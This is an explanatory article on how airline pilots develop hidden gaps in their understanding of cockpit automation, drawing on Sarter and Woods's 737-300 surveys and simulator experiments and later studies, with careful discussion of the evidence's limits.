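# Why rarely encountered situations keep operators' knowledge gaps hidden in complex automated systems

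## What is a knowledge gap in someone who runs an automated system?

A knowledge gap is a part of an automated system's behaviour that its operator overlooks or misunderstands. Operators are people who direct a machine that does much of the work by itself, such as pilots, anaesthetists and drivers who use driver assistance. They can do this well for years while understanding only part of how the machine behaves. Researchers study these gaps in human factors, which covers how people and equipment work together, and in cognitive engineering, which concentrates on what people know, notice and decide while they use complicated tools.

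The idea that such gaps can stay hidden even from the people who have them owes much to Sarter and Woods of Ohio State University. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a collection of four papers prepared for NASA, they described airline pilots who handled their automation competently on ordinary flights but seemed not to know the limits of their understanding of it. They suggested that the gaps stay hidden because pilots can work around them, the situations that would expose them are rare, and the equipment gives poor feedback.

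### From controlling a machine to supervising one

A pilot flying by hand pulls the control column, sees the nose rise, and eases off when it has risen far enough, measuring and correcting many times a minute. In an automated cockpit, the pilot sets a target, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet, and a computer measures, compares and corrects until the aircraft reaches it. Engineers call this "closing the control loop". A thermostat does the same when it switches a heater on and off to hold a room at a set temperature.

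The operator's work in an automated system is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defined it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They found it in power plants, ship and vehicle propulsion, military command systems and modern aircraft. They pointed out that supervisory control reduces manual work but makes the whole system depend on the operator's decisions and exposes it to errors in them. They also reported that industry was adopting the technology whether or not anyone knew how to design for it, and that researchers knew little about the strategies operators used or how errors arose.

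Supervising an automated system requires different knowledge from controlling it by hand. A pilot flying by hand needs a feel for how the aircraft responds to the controls, and learns this continuously while flying. A pilot supervising the automation needs to know what the computer will do, perhaps ten minutes from now, in conditions that have not yet arisen. Sarter and Woods wrote that pilots have to stay "ahead of" the automation because its behaviour can change for reasons other than the pilot's latest instruction. They also cited Earl Wiener, who had surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s and said the most common questions in such cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

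### The flight management system of the Boeing 737-300

Most of the early evidence comes from the Boeing 737-300, a twin-engined airliner with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace many of the older dials. Its flight management system is the set of computers and panels that pilots use to set the aircraft's path, speed and altitude.

Pilots give it instructions in two places. One is the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen. Each pilot has one and uses it to type in the route as a sequence of targets. Pilots call this "programming". The data are spread over many pages and the screen shows only a little at a time, so pilots have to know which page holds the item they need. Once the route is in, the pilot hands over the flying by selecting lateral navigation, which steers the aircraft along the route, and vertical navigation, which manages its climbs and descents.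 The aircraft can then follow the whole sequence without further instructions. This works best in cruise, when the plan is unlikely to change.

The other place is the mode control panel, which is simpler. It has knobs for speed, heading, altitude and rate of climb or descent. The pilot dials in a single value and presses a button, and the autopilot reaches that value and holds it until the pilot selects something else. Near an airport, where air traffic controllers change their instructions at short notice, this is usually quicker.

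Each of these buttons selects a mode, a setting that determines what the automation controls and how it responds to a given input. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods for changing altitude alone, at different levels of automation. A pilot can program the change on the keyboard unit and leave it to vertical navigation. A pilot can also dial in the new altitude and select either the level change mode or the vertical speed mode, which lets the pilot specify how many feet per minute the aircraft should climb. Another method is to pull on the control column with the autopilot engaged, after which the autopilot holds the resulting rate of climb.

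The modes also change without a command from the pilot. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the automation routinely switches to a mode that holds that altitude. Other changes protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for a climb so steep that the aircraft begins to lose too much speed, the automation switches to level change mode to keep the airspeed safe. The rate of climb may then change sharply, even though nobody in the cockpit has touched anything.

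Labels on one of the main flight screens show which modes are active. The targets for those modes may be elsewhere, in the windows of the mode control panel or on a page of the keyboard unit that is not currently displayed. A pilot who wants to know both has to gather the information from these separate places, often while busy with other tasks.

### Knowing how it works and knowing how to work it

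Sarter and Woods distinguish between knowing how the system works and knowing how to work the system. The first means knowing what each mode controls, what starts it and what ends it. The second is closer to a skill, and includes choosing a suitable mode, remembering the key presses that activate it, switching smoothly between modes, and finding the indication that confirms which mode and target are active. A supervisor needs both kinds of knowledge across a wide range of circumstances, including critical ones that seldom occur.

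During takeoff in a 737-300, the autothrottle, the part of the automation that moves the thrust levers, pushes the levers forward to takeoff power and keeps doing so below 64 knots. If the pilot abandons the takeoff at 40 knots and pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. From 64 knots upward, the levers stay where the pilot puts them, so the pilot doesn't need to disconnect it.

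Sarter and Woods asked pilots in a simulator how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. One of those who included the extra step said he thought it was standard procedure, but he did not know what would happen if he left it out. The step was correct, so an observer who only watched his actions would have wrongly concluded that he understood the reason for it. Someone who knows only the procedure can manage until circumstances differ from those it was written for, but then lacks the knowledge to work out a new one.

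### Mental models, gaps and bugs

An operator's mental model is what they believe about how the system works and what it will do next. A pilot uses one when they select level change and expect the aircraft to descend to the dialled altitude and stay there. Nobody has or needs a complete mental model of a flight management system, but a gap becomes a problem when it concerns what the aircraft is about to do.

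To start a programmed descent, a pilot must enter the descent and its starting point on the keyboard unit, select vertical navigation, and set a lower altitude on the mode control panel. The last step is necessary because, as a safeguard, the altitude set on that panel limits what vertical navigation can do. If the pilot skips it, the aircraft passes the planned point at cruising altitude and its airspeed falls. A pilot whose mental model leaves out this connection between the two panels has a knowledge gap.

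Sometimes an operator has a wrong belief in place of the missing knowledge, which researchers call a bug. An operator who simply lacks the knowledge may hesitate, but one with a bug is confident in the wrong answer. For example, the approach mode of the 737-300 guides the aircraft down to the runway along two radio signals, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. Once the aircraft has captured both, pressing the approach button a second time does not release the mode. The pilot has to press the go-around switches on the throttles, turn off the autopilot and both flight directors (the systems that display steering guidance), or retune a radio. It is natural to believe that a second press would work, because many household devices switch off that way. A pilot who believed this would lose valuable seconds if a controller ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft.

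A third condition, inert knowledge, looks like a knowledge gap but is not one. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a survey of research on accidents in complex systems, describes it as knowledge that a person can recall in some settings but not where it is needed. In the abandoned takeoff, some pilots could correctly describe in the debriefing what the autothrottle does during takeoff, but had not used that knowledge when the question of stopping at 40 knots came up. An oral examination would not have revealed the problem. Woods and colleagues therefore hold that it is not enough to show that someone knows a fact; the person must also be able to recall it under the conditions of the task.

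These distinctions make gaps hard to count. A wrong action may come from a gap, a bug or inert knowledge, and an operator may act correctly by following a recipe. Telling these causes apart requires both watching what operators do and asking them why.

### Gaps an operator knows about, and hidden ones

Operators are aware of some of their gaps. In a survey by Sarter and Woods, several airline pilots said they did not understand features they rarely used, such as one for reaching a point on the route at a required time, and did not think these features critically important. They may have been right. Either way, a pilot who knows about such a gap can look the feature up, ask a colleague, or choose not to use it.

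A hidden gap is one the operator doesn't know about, so none of those remedies is available. After the simulator flights, some pilots made remarks such as "I never knew that I did not know this." Operators can't ask about something they believe is settled or have never thought about.

Calibration is the technical term for how closely a person's confidence in their knowledge matches its accuracy. Pilots who say they do not understand the required-time feature, and in fact do not, are well calibrated on that point. A pilot who feels sure of how to leave the approach mode, but is wrong, is miscalibrated. Sarter and Woods and the later book both distinguish calibration from expertise. A trainee with a short, accurate list of what he has yet to learn may be better calibrated than a captain who knows far more but believes that knowledge is complete.

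### The claim as Sarter and Woods made it

Sarter and Woods make the claim about hidden gaps cautiously in their paper on the simulator study, which is part of the 1993 NASA collection and was published in a journal in 1994. They compared pilots' survey answers with the performance of twenty pilots in the simulator, where the problems were more numerous and more severe than they had expected from the surveys. They took this as "some indication" that pilots were overconfident about how well they understood the system, and listed factors that "could contribute" to this overconfidence.

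The first is the workaround, in which an operator reaches the goal by a familiar method that avoids a part of the system they do not understand. For example, a pilot who is told to descend but is unsure how vertical navigation will treat the change can dial the new altitude into the mode control panel and select level change. The aircraft descends as instructed and the pilot has made no mistake, but has learned nothing about vertical navigation.

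Pilots may rarely encounter the flight situations that force them to deal with parts of the automation they understand poorly, such as a takeoff abandoned below 64 knots. On every takeoff that continues normally, a pilot who misunderstands the autothrottle does the same things and gets the same result as one who understands it correctly.

The remaining factor is feedback, the information the operator gets about what the automation is doing. According to earlier work on calibration by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren, people's sense of how much they know depends on whether they get feedback, what form it takes, and how much attention using it requires. If the displays don't clearly show what the automation did and why, an operator with a wrong expectation may never find out that it was wrong.

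The three factors also reinforce one another. An operator who always uses the familiar method will meet fewer situations that test the unfamiliar one, and so is partly responsible for their rarity. Sarter and Woods also observed that an operator may not recognize a revealing situation when it occurs, because the displays show too little sign of it. The operator then learns little more than if it had never occurred.

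Woods, Sarter and colleagues repeated the passage almost word for word a year later. They listed workarounds, infrequent situations and feedback as three separate factors, whereas the earlier paper had grouped the first two. They also replaced "pilots" with "practitioners", citing studies of physicians using computerised devices in operating rooms, and judged the phenomenon "probably ubiquitous". This was limited evidence for extending the claim from the cockpit to other workplaces, and it was not yet independent, because Woods and his co-author Richard Cook, a physician, had helped write the medical studies.

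In both versions, Sarter and Woods wrote only that the three causes "could contribute", and that caution is warranted. The simulator study tested what pilots knew and did during a flight of about an hour. It did not record how often the same pilots used workarounds in airline service, count how often they met situations there that would reveal knowledge gaps, or compare cockpits that gave good and poor feedback. The three causes fit what the researchers saw, but the researchers did not measure how much any of them contributed. Sarter and Woods also held the displays partly responsible, and how much of the difficulty is a matter of knowledge at all remains in dispute.

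## How do we know that experienced pilots have gaps they are unaware of?

Pilots cannot report gaps they don't know they have, so Sarter and Woods did more than survey them. They asked airline pilots what puzzled them about the automation of the Boeing 737-300, watched other pilots learning to use it, and then put twenty pilots through a simulated flight based on the difficulties they had collected. They published the survey and training observations in 1992 and the simulator experiment in 1994.

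### The survey of 737-300 pilots

Sarter and Woods's survey extended Wiener's earlier work on the Boeing 757. Among Wiener's pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% said the automation still surprised them, and about 20% said it still had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots, and also asked them to describe as many surprises and unclear modes as they could.

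The questionnaire went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. On average, those who replied had 944 hours on the 737-300 and more than 7,700 hours of flying altogether. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

Pilots with less experience were more likely to say there were modes they did not understand. The share was 51% among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, and between a quarter and a third among those with more. The difference was larger between pilots without earlier experience of another glass cockpit (54%) and those with it (11%). But only 19 pilots had such experience, so the 11% represents two people.

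Pilots may well fill their gaps as they fly, but the figures would look the same if they merely stopped running into the gaps and came to feel that they understood the system, because the questionnaire measured only what pilots thought they knew. The reply rate of about 15% is another weakness. Pilots who had had a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, which would make the difficulties look more common than they were.

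### What had surprised them

The descriptions are more informative than the percentages. The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. In nine more, vertical navigation failed to start a descent at the planned point.

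One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so but left the original altitude in the keyboard unit. The aircraft then stayed level at the point where it should have begun its descent. By the time the crew worked out why, they had flown past that point and their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path. The speed rose to the aircraft's limit, and the descent set off an alert at air traffic control. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect.

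Another 54 reports concerned data entry. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that worked in one aircraft produced the message "Invalid Entry" in another. This contributed to some aircraft missing their assigned altitudes, but it has little to do with hidden gaps, because a pilot knows at once that something is wrong when the computer rejects an entry.

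The 28 reports of modes changing without a command are more relevant here. Most described the protective switch from vertical speed mode to level change mode. Pilots also described losing track of which target the aircraft was following (10 reports) and being surprised by values that did not carry over from one page of the keyboard unit to another (9 reports). For instance, if a pilot reduced the speed on the cruise page, the descent page kept its old value, so the aircraft could speed up at the start of the descent, when the pilot expected it to slow down.

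These reports show that experienced pilots had incomplete mental models, but not how many gaps remained hidden. Pilots could only report gaps they had already discovered, through a surprise or in some other way. For example, a pilot who had never abandoned a takeoff at low speed had no surprise from that situation to report.

### Watching pilots learn the aircraft

For the training study, Sarter observed ten crews during 15 sessions in a 737-300 trainer. The pilots were experienced, but new to this aircraft. Each three-hour session simulated a complete flight, and the later sessions included system failures. The instructor often stopped the simulation to ask a question or discuss what had happened, so Sarter could compare what the pilots did with how they explained it.

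In the early sessions, the pilots had trouble with basics such as finding the right page or typing data in the right format, but these problems soon faded. In the last three sessions, the errors and questions were about how the system worked: which conditions a mode needed before it would engage, how to get out of it, and what target vertical navigation was using. Many pilots could operate the system by following set procedures but still had difficulty when a task was complex or new to them.

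The line pilots in the survey had reported the same kinds of difficulty, even though some had been flying the aircraft for years. The agreement matters because the two methods have different faults. A survey depends on what pilots remember and choose to tell, while an observer can see mistakes that a pilot would never report. But the training study relied on one observer, and the paper lists the most frequent problems without giving the number of pilots who had each.

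Sarter also noticed that training could leave gaps in pilots' knowledge. Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who already knew a glass cockpit with one who did not. The newcomer sometimes held back questions because he felt he was slowing his partner down. The partner, who was ready to explore the finer points, had to wait while the newcomer practised the basics.

### A flight built from known difficulties

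Sarter and Woods designed the experiment to expose gaps that ordinary flying does not reveal. They recruited twenty airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged 1,011 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on the aircraft and had no glass-cockpit hours, but they averaged over 5,000 flying hours overall.

Each pilot flew for about 60 minutes, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in a simulator that had the normal instruments but no motion or outside view. An instructor sat in the other pilot's seat and acted as air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures, and recorded the pilot's actions and words on a sheet prepared in advance with the possible courses of action.

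Sarter and Woods made the simulated flight realistic and worked with a flight instructor to turn the earlier difficulties into probes. Each probe was a task or question that tested one piece of a pilot's knowledge. Some required the pilot to act. Others were questions about imagined events, which the experimenters asked during quiet parts of the flight without stopping the simulation.

| Earlier difficulty | Probe in the simulated flight |
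|---|---|
| Modes that change without a command (28 survey reports) | Ask what happens if the pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode |
| Losing track of the active target (10 reports) | Set the thrust pointer on the engine display to a value different from the computer's, and ask which one the autothrottle will follow |
| Values that do not carry over between pages (9 reports) | Have the pilot enter new cruise values, and ask whether they will also apply to the descent |
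| The little-used "speed descent" in vertical navigation (8 reports) | Ask after the flight how it controls airspeed and where it ends |
| An approach mode that will not release (6 reports) | Ask how to leave the mode if a controller orders a change of heading and altitude |
| Uncertainty after partial failures (3 reports) | Cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft's angle of descent |
| Knowing what the autothrottle does but not applying it (seen in training) | Ask how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots |

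The flight also included routine tasks so that the experimenters could distinguish a general lack of skill from specific gaps in knowledge. Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty changing the route, intercepting a radial (a line of bearing from a radio beacon), setting up a holding pattern, installing an approach or entering altitude restrictions. An instructor who checked only these tasks would have had little reason to doubt that the pilots understood the system.

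Pilots' choice of method can hide gaps in their knowledge. To intercept a radial, they can use either a simple mode on the mode control panel or lateral navigation. Lateral navigation only flies towards a point, so a pilot who wants to follow a radial outward has to create a waypoint somewhere along it. All six trainees and half of the experienced pilots had difficulty doing the task this way. Most of the experienced pilots preferred the simpler mode, so the difficulty would seldom have come up on an ordinary flight.

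### Abandoning the takeoff at 40 knots

The clearest case was the takeoff abandoned at 40 knots, described earlier. In that situation, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. One of the main displays shows "N1" while the autothrottle is driving the levers, and changes to "THR HOLD" (throttle hold) at 64 knots.

Pilots usually abandon a takeoff by pulling the thrust levers back, selecting reverse thrust and braking. This procedure is correct for most of the takeoff run, but it is missing a step at the start of the run, when few pilots ever have to abandon a takeoff.

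Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each of the twenty pilots how he would abort the takeoff at 40 knots, and stressed the speed. Sixteen described the usual procedure but left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand "just in case". They later argued that this would have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think of holding them.

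Three of those sixteen knew what the autothrottle did but had not applied that knowledge, which is the problem of inert knowledge. The other thirteen did not understand how it behaved during takeoff. Four pilots gave the right procedure at once, but one of them, the pilot mentioned earlier, did not know the reason for the extra step. So about fourteen of the twenty seem to have had a real knowledge gap, and only three both understood the autothrottle and used what they knew.

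The experimenters got a similar result when they asked which labels the pilots expected to see during the takeoff run. Five named both "N1" and "THR HOLD", twelve named one of them, and three could not name either. The labels show which stage the autothrottle has reached, but they are of limited use to a pilot who doesn't know that there are two stages.

### Leaving the approach mode and losing the glideslope

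The probe about the approach mode came from an incident in the survey. A crew was on final descent, with the aircraft following both radio signals to the runway, when a controller told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left to make room for other traffic. They tried the altitude hold and heading modes, but neither engaged. They eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems.

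In the simulator, seven of the twenty pilots could not name any way of leaving the mode. Three knew all three working methods, and three knew two of them. The remaining seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Six pilots thought pressing the approach button again would work, and five thought selecting another vertical mode would. Five thought turning off either the autopilot or the flight directors was enough, but they would have had to turn off both. Four would have selected a different mode for steering.

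The paper is inconsistent about how many pilots held these wrong beliefs. In the results section, Sarter and Woods report that seven pilots mixed working and useless methods, but in the discussion they write that fourteen suggested at least one ineffective approach. They may have reached fourteen by adding the seven pilots who knew no method at all, although they do not say so. By the count in the results section, seven pilots had no answer and another seven might have lost time on a wrong one.

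Sarter and Woods also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that gives the angle of descent to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The glideslope pointer and the steering bars vanished from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the main display. The observer did not time the delays.

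Once the pilots had noticed the loss, 54% could explain what it meant. Only 15% knew that it would have a different effect below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect, and 23% could answer neither question. These percentages cannot describe twenty pilots, since each would count for 5%, but they would fit seven, two and three pilots out of thirteen. Some pilots probably missed this part of the test, but the paper gives no number.

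Another question was about the go-around mode, which helps pilots break off a landing and climb away. It becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this height, and eight knew that the mode depended on height but couldn't say which. Three wrongly assumed that it became available when the aircraft captured the glideslope, and four had no idea. In the terms introduced earlier, those three had a bug, while the four who had no idea had a gap they were at least aware of once asked.

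### What the experienced pilots knew better

Airline experience did help with some things. None of the fourteen experienced pilots had trouble programming an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, while five of the six trainees could not describe how to do it. At some point, five trainees but only two experienced pilots entered a new target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it. All six trainees gave a wrong answer about what happens when a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode.

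Five of the fourteen experienced pilots also got that last question wrong, and five engaged the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude on the mode control panel and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks: intercepting the radial by lateral navigation, predicting the effect of the steep climb, and programming the intermediate descent. They reported no major advantage for experience on the abandoned takeoff, the approach mode or the glideslope failure, but with only six trainees, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

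### How far the experiment supports the claim

The experiment gives good evidence that many of these pilots had knowledge gaps, but weaker evidence that they were unaware of them.

The pilots volunteered in response to a notice or an approach from the airline's training department, and all of them flew or were learning to fly the same type of aircraft. Volunteers may be keener and better informed than their colleagues, or may come forward because they feel they need the practice. Twenty pilots are also too few to estimate what share of all airline pilots would have failed a given probe. Because the probes were drawn from a list of known difficulties, a failure rate of 80% on one of them does not show how much of the whole system a pilot understands.

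Many results rest on what pilots said they would do, and no pilot actually abandoned a takeoff. A pilot who did so would have felt the levers push against his hand and might have reacted correctly without knowing the rule. But he would have had only a second or two to think, whereas the pilots in the experiment could take their time and could guess from the question that something about 40 knots was special. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The approach mode that failed to start a descent and the slow reactions to the lost glideslope are stronger evidence, because in those cases the pilots had to deal with an aircraft that was behaving unexpectedly.

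Sarter and Woods also made no recording, so nobody else could check how the observer had scored an ambiguous answer. They explained that pilots and their unions were very unlikely to agree to video, and argued, perhaps rightly, that a knowledgeable observer with a prepared sheet was a better way to collect the data anyway.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from gaps to overconfidence. Sarter and Woods inferred overconfidence from the mismatch, described earlier, between the twenty pilots' performance and other pilots' survey answers. They did not ask the twenty pilots how well they thought they understood each feature before testing them on it.

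This comparison can establish little about how many pilots were overconfident. In the 737-300 survey, 39% of pilots denied that there were modes and features they did not understand. If the twenty pilots in the simulator had answered the same way, about eight would have denied it. About fourteen did not understand the autothrottle during takeoff. Eight and fourteen add up to two more than twenty, so at least two pilots must have belonged to both groups, but as many as eight could have. A pilot who admits to gaps and then fails a probe is not overconfident, and 45% of the surveyed pilots had admitted to them.

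Sarter and Woods themselves raised another explanation for the mismatch. Pilots may have reported little trouble with abandoned takeoffs in surveys because few of them have had to abandon one. In that case, the lack of reports would not necessarily mean that pilots believed they knew the answer.

The pilots' comments after the flight are more direct evidence of hidden gaps. The pilot who said "I never knew that I did not know this," quoted earlier, added, "I just never thought about this situation." This suggests that "overconfident" may be the wrong word for some pilots, because someone who has never thought about stopping at 40 knots has no belief about it to be confident in. But the paper reports only that "some" participants made such comments, so the comments show that hidden gaps exist but not how common they are.

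### Did the same thing happen on other aircraft?

The 737-300 was an early glass cockpit, and the results might reflect its particular design. Sarter and Woods took up this possibility with the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority and acts more on its own. In *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent: Operational Experiences and Automation Surprises on the Airbus A-320* (1997), they collected A320 pilots' accounts of automation surprises and asked the pilots how they monitored the aircraft. In a second study under the same main title, Sarter and Woods (2000) used a full-mission simulation and again concentrated on pilots' understanding of what the automation was doing and would do next. They insisted that a lack of such understanding is not simply the pilot's problem.

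Woods and Sarter (1998) drew their findings together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the operator's mental model has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback. They also found that simulator studies brought out a variety of problems, while in airline service the same breakdowns occurred only occasionally and mostly did no harm, though a small number contributed to an accident. This difference matters when interpreting the 737-300 experiment, which was designed to test whether pilots could cope with certain situations and could not measure how often they would have to.

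Boeing's own researchers found at least one similar misconception. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, quotes their 2004 report that some pilots wrongly assumed vertical navigation always takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believes this is likely to forget that the altitude set on the mode control panel can keep the aircraft from reaching the programmed altitude. Several 737-300 pilots had described this mistake in 1992.

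In a 1995 simulator experiment mentioned in the same article, researchers made the vertical mode change without a command. Eleven of twelve pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, although the display had shown each change normally. The pilots may not have understood what the new mode would do, or they may never have noticed its label.

### Accidents and ordinary flights

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is a much broader review by a joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' representatives and researchers. It drew on accident and incident investigations, pilots' confidential reports, observers' accounts of normal flights, and interviews with airlines and training organisations. Investigators had identified some lack of knowledge in over 40% of the accidents reviewed and 30% of the major incidents. Errors in selecting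 a mode were involved in 27% of the accidents.

The 40% figure is easy to overinterpret. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the share of accidents to which poor knowledge of the automatic flight systems contributed, but the group that produced the figure used a wider category. Its list of missing knowledge starts with the automation and its modes, but also covers cockpit teamwork, recovery from unusual attitudes, and the aircraft's aerodynamic limits. The group had also set out to study how pilots manage an aircraft's flight path, so its selection of accidents was likely to include many in which such knowledge mattered.

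The report also doesn't measure whether pilots were aware of what they did not know. It found that pilots had been overconfident in the automated systems in roughly a quarter of the accidents, but a pilot can trust the autopilot too much while knowing that he doesn't understand it.

The accounts of normal flights address the question more directly because they do not begin with an accident. Among crews whose observers had marked down their use of automation, those with a lack of knowledge involved were much more likely to end up off their intended path. Following the standard procedures for announcing and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from confusion. Crews who avoided it could anticipate what a mode would do, and they briefed each other about it beyond what the procedures required. Observers rated these crews highly, but seldom gave poor marks to crews who failed to anticipate,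 because such failures were so common that observers considered them normal.

That finding supports the distinction Sarter and Woods had drawn between following a recipe and understanding the system, and it comes from flights on which nobody was asking trick questions. The support is not entirely independent, though, because both Sarter and Woods were members of the group.

### Surveys since 2010

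The group also cited Holder's 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide. In their first six months on their current aircraft, 61% of the pilots had repeatedly struggled to complete tasks with the flight management system, and only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. Of those surveyed, 42% said they had learned the practical use of the system on ordinary passenger flights, and 62% needed three to twelve months of such flying to feel comfortable with it.

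Pilots can feel comfortable with a system they don't fully understand. A pilot might feel comfortable because he has closed the gaps left by training or because he has found methods that avoid them, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the two. The survey does confirm that initial training leaves much unlearned, and that pilots do much of their remaining learning in conditions where rare situations seldom come up.

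Automation also still surprises pilots. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by de Boer and Hurts in which pilots reported about three automation surprises a year on average. In a survey of 145 airline pilots by Joris Field, summarised in *Automation Surprise* on the aviation website Avi-Go, pilots reported two episodes of mode confusion a year. Vertical navigation was the largest source, as it had been in 1992. The figures are close, but they measure different things. An automation surprise need not reveal a gap in the pilot's knowledge, because it can result from a failed sensor, for example.

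If a pilot meets only two or three surprises a year, the pilot has few chances to learn from the aircraft's behavior that a belief is wrong. That figure also includes only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. Neither the 1992 survey nor the later ones could measure gaps that no flight had yet exposed.

### A recent test of understanding

In the experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, pilots had to fly to show what they understood, which is an important improvement on the older experiment. The researchers recruited 45 Dutch general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, and gave them all the same short lesson on how an autopilot works. The pilots then practised in three groups of fifteen, which differed in how freely they could explore and how much the instructor guided them. Afterwards each pilot flew six test scenarios in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined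 aircraft.

Each scenario involved the failure of a sensor, part of the automation, or one of the mechanisms that move the aircraft's controls. The pilot had to work out what had gone wrong and choose the most capable mode that would still function. To do this he needed to know what each mode depended on, because knowing only its name and the button that selects it would not help much.

Pilots who had explored the failures with some guidance were more likely to diagnose them correctly than pilots in either other group. All 45 had heard the same explanation of the system, so the explanation alone did not determine how well they could use it. This agrees with Sarter and Woods's finding that some pilots could describe the autothrottle but did not think of it when they had to stop.

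We cannot learn much about veterans' hidden gaps from the experiment, though. After each scenario the pilots rated their anxiety and surprise, not their confidence in their diagnosis. The researchers also excluded anyone qualified on a specific aircraft type, because such pilots already have a great deal of experience with automation. Sarter and Woods had been looking for unrecognised gaps in those same pilots.

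## Why do operators settle on a few methods?

A 737-300 pilot can change altitude in at least five ways, but a pilot who has one that works can fly for years without needing all the others. An operator's repertoire is the set of available methods that the operator actually uses. Sarter and Woods found that pilots tended to adopt a small repertoire and stick with it. This helps keep knowledge gaps hidden, because pilots who never use part of the automation are unlikely to discover that they have misunderstood it.

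### How a workaround becomes a habit

Suppose a newly trained pilot is unsure about vertical navigation, so he descends with level change, the workaround described earlier. The next time a controller tells him to descend, he selects it again, a little faster. After a few months, he does it out of habit.

To use vertical navigation for those descents, he would have to learn what it does, remember the key presses and know which page shows its target. Each time, he would also have to decide whether it suited the situation better than the method he already had. In ten of the survey reports, pilots mentioned the problem of having multiple methods, and some found the number of ways to do certain tasks overwhelming. Pilots in training often said they were unsure whether there was another way to reach a goal, or how to choose between the ways they knew. Sarter and Woods suggest that keeping to a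 few methods spares pilots these decisions as well as the work of learning more functions.

A pilot who relies on a few familiar methods still reaches the right altitude, so the controller is satisfied and the pilot has no failure to explain. Sarter and Woods argue that the pilot's incentive to understand the system better may fade with time, because he can work around the parts he doesn't understand and seldom meets a situation that requires them. They add that airline flying may not leave enough time to explore the options or work out why something surprising happened.

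A pilot can settle on a few methods without being lazy or careless. On any given flight, the familiar method is probably his best choice, because he knows it and a passenger flight is a poor time to practice another. Learning another method would help him only on some later flight, if at all.

Sarter and Woods inferred this explanation from pilots' reports and from what they saw in training and in the simulator. They did not follow the same pilots from training through years of service, so they could not observe the incentive weaken.

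### Escaping to the simpler panel

Pilots described the mode control panel to Sarter and Woods as if it were a separate system, one they could "escape" to when using the keyboard unit became too complicated or time ran short. Engineers see both as parts of one flight management system, but they feel different to pilots because the panel's modes mostly respond only to the pilot's latest instruction, while an entry on the keyboard unit may take effect much later in the flight. Using the panel also means less time looking down at a keyboard.

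Wiener called equipment "clumsy automation" if it helps most when the operator has little to do and adds work when the operator is busy. Switching from the keyboard unit to the panel when the unit becomes difficult to use is a good way to deal with clumsy automation. But it probably limits what pilots learn, because they practise with the unit mainly when it is easy. A pilot could log a thousand hours with vertical navigation and spend very few of them in conditions that test his understanding of it.

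### What pilots chose in the simulator

The simulated flight included three tasks that pilots could do either by programming the keyboard unit or by using the mode control panel. The experimenters asked the twenty pilots to use the automation as they would in airline service, noted which method each pilot chose first, and then asked what other methods the pilot knew. The table shows how many pilots chose the keyboard unit, calculated from the paper's percentages.

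| Task | New pilots choosing the keyboard unit | Experienced pilots choosing the keyboard unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a radial at low altitude | 5 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
| Climb to 5,000 feet with a speed restriction | 0 of 6 | 3 of 14 |
| Make an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet to avoid traffic | 1 of 6 | 11 of 14 |

The experienced pilots' choices make sense. Most of the pilots used the panel for the first two tasks, which came at low altitude, where a pilot should not spend long looking down at a keyboard. At 29,000 feet, most of them programmed the descent. They said they had enough time and that they preferred to change the vertical navigation data right away, because switching to another descent mode and back made it harder to keep track of the active modes and targets.

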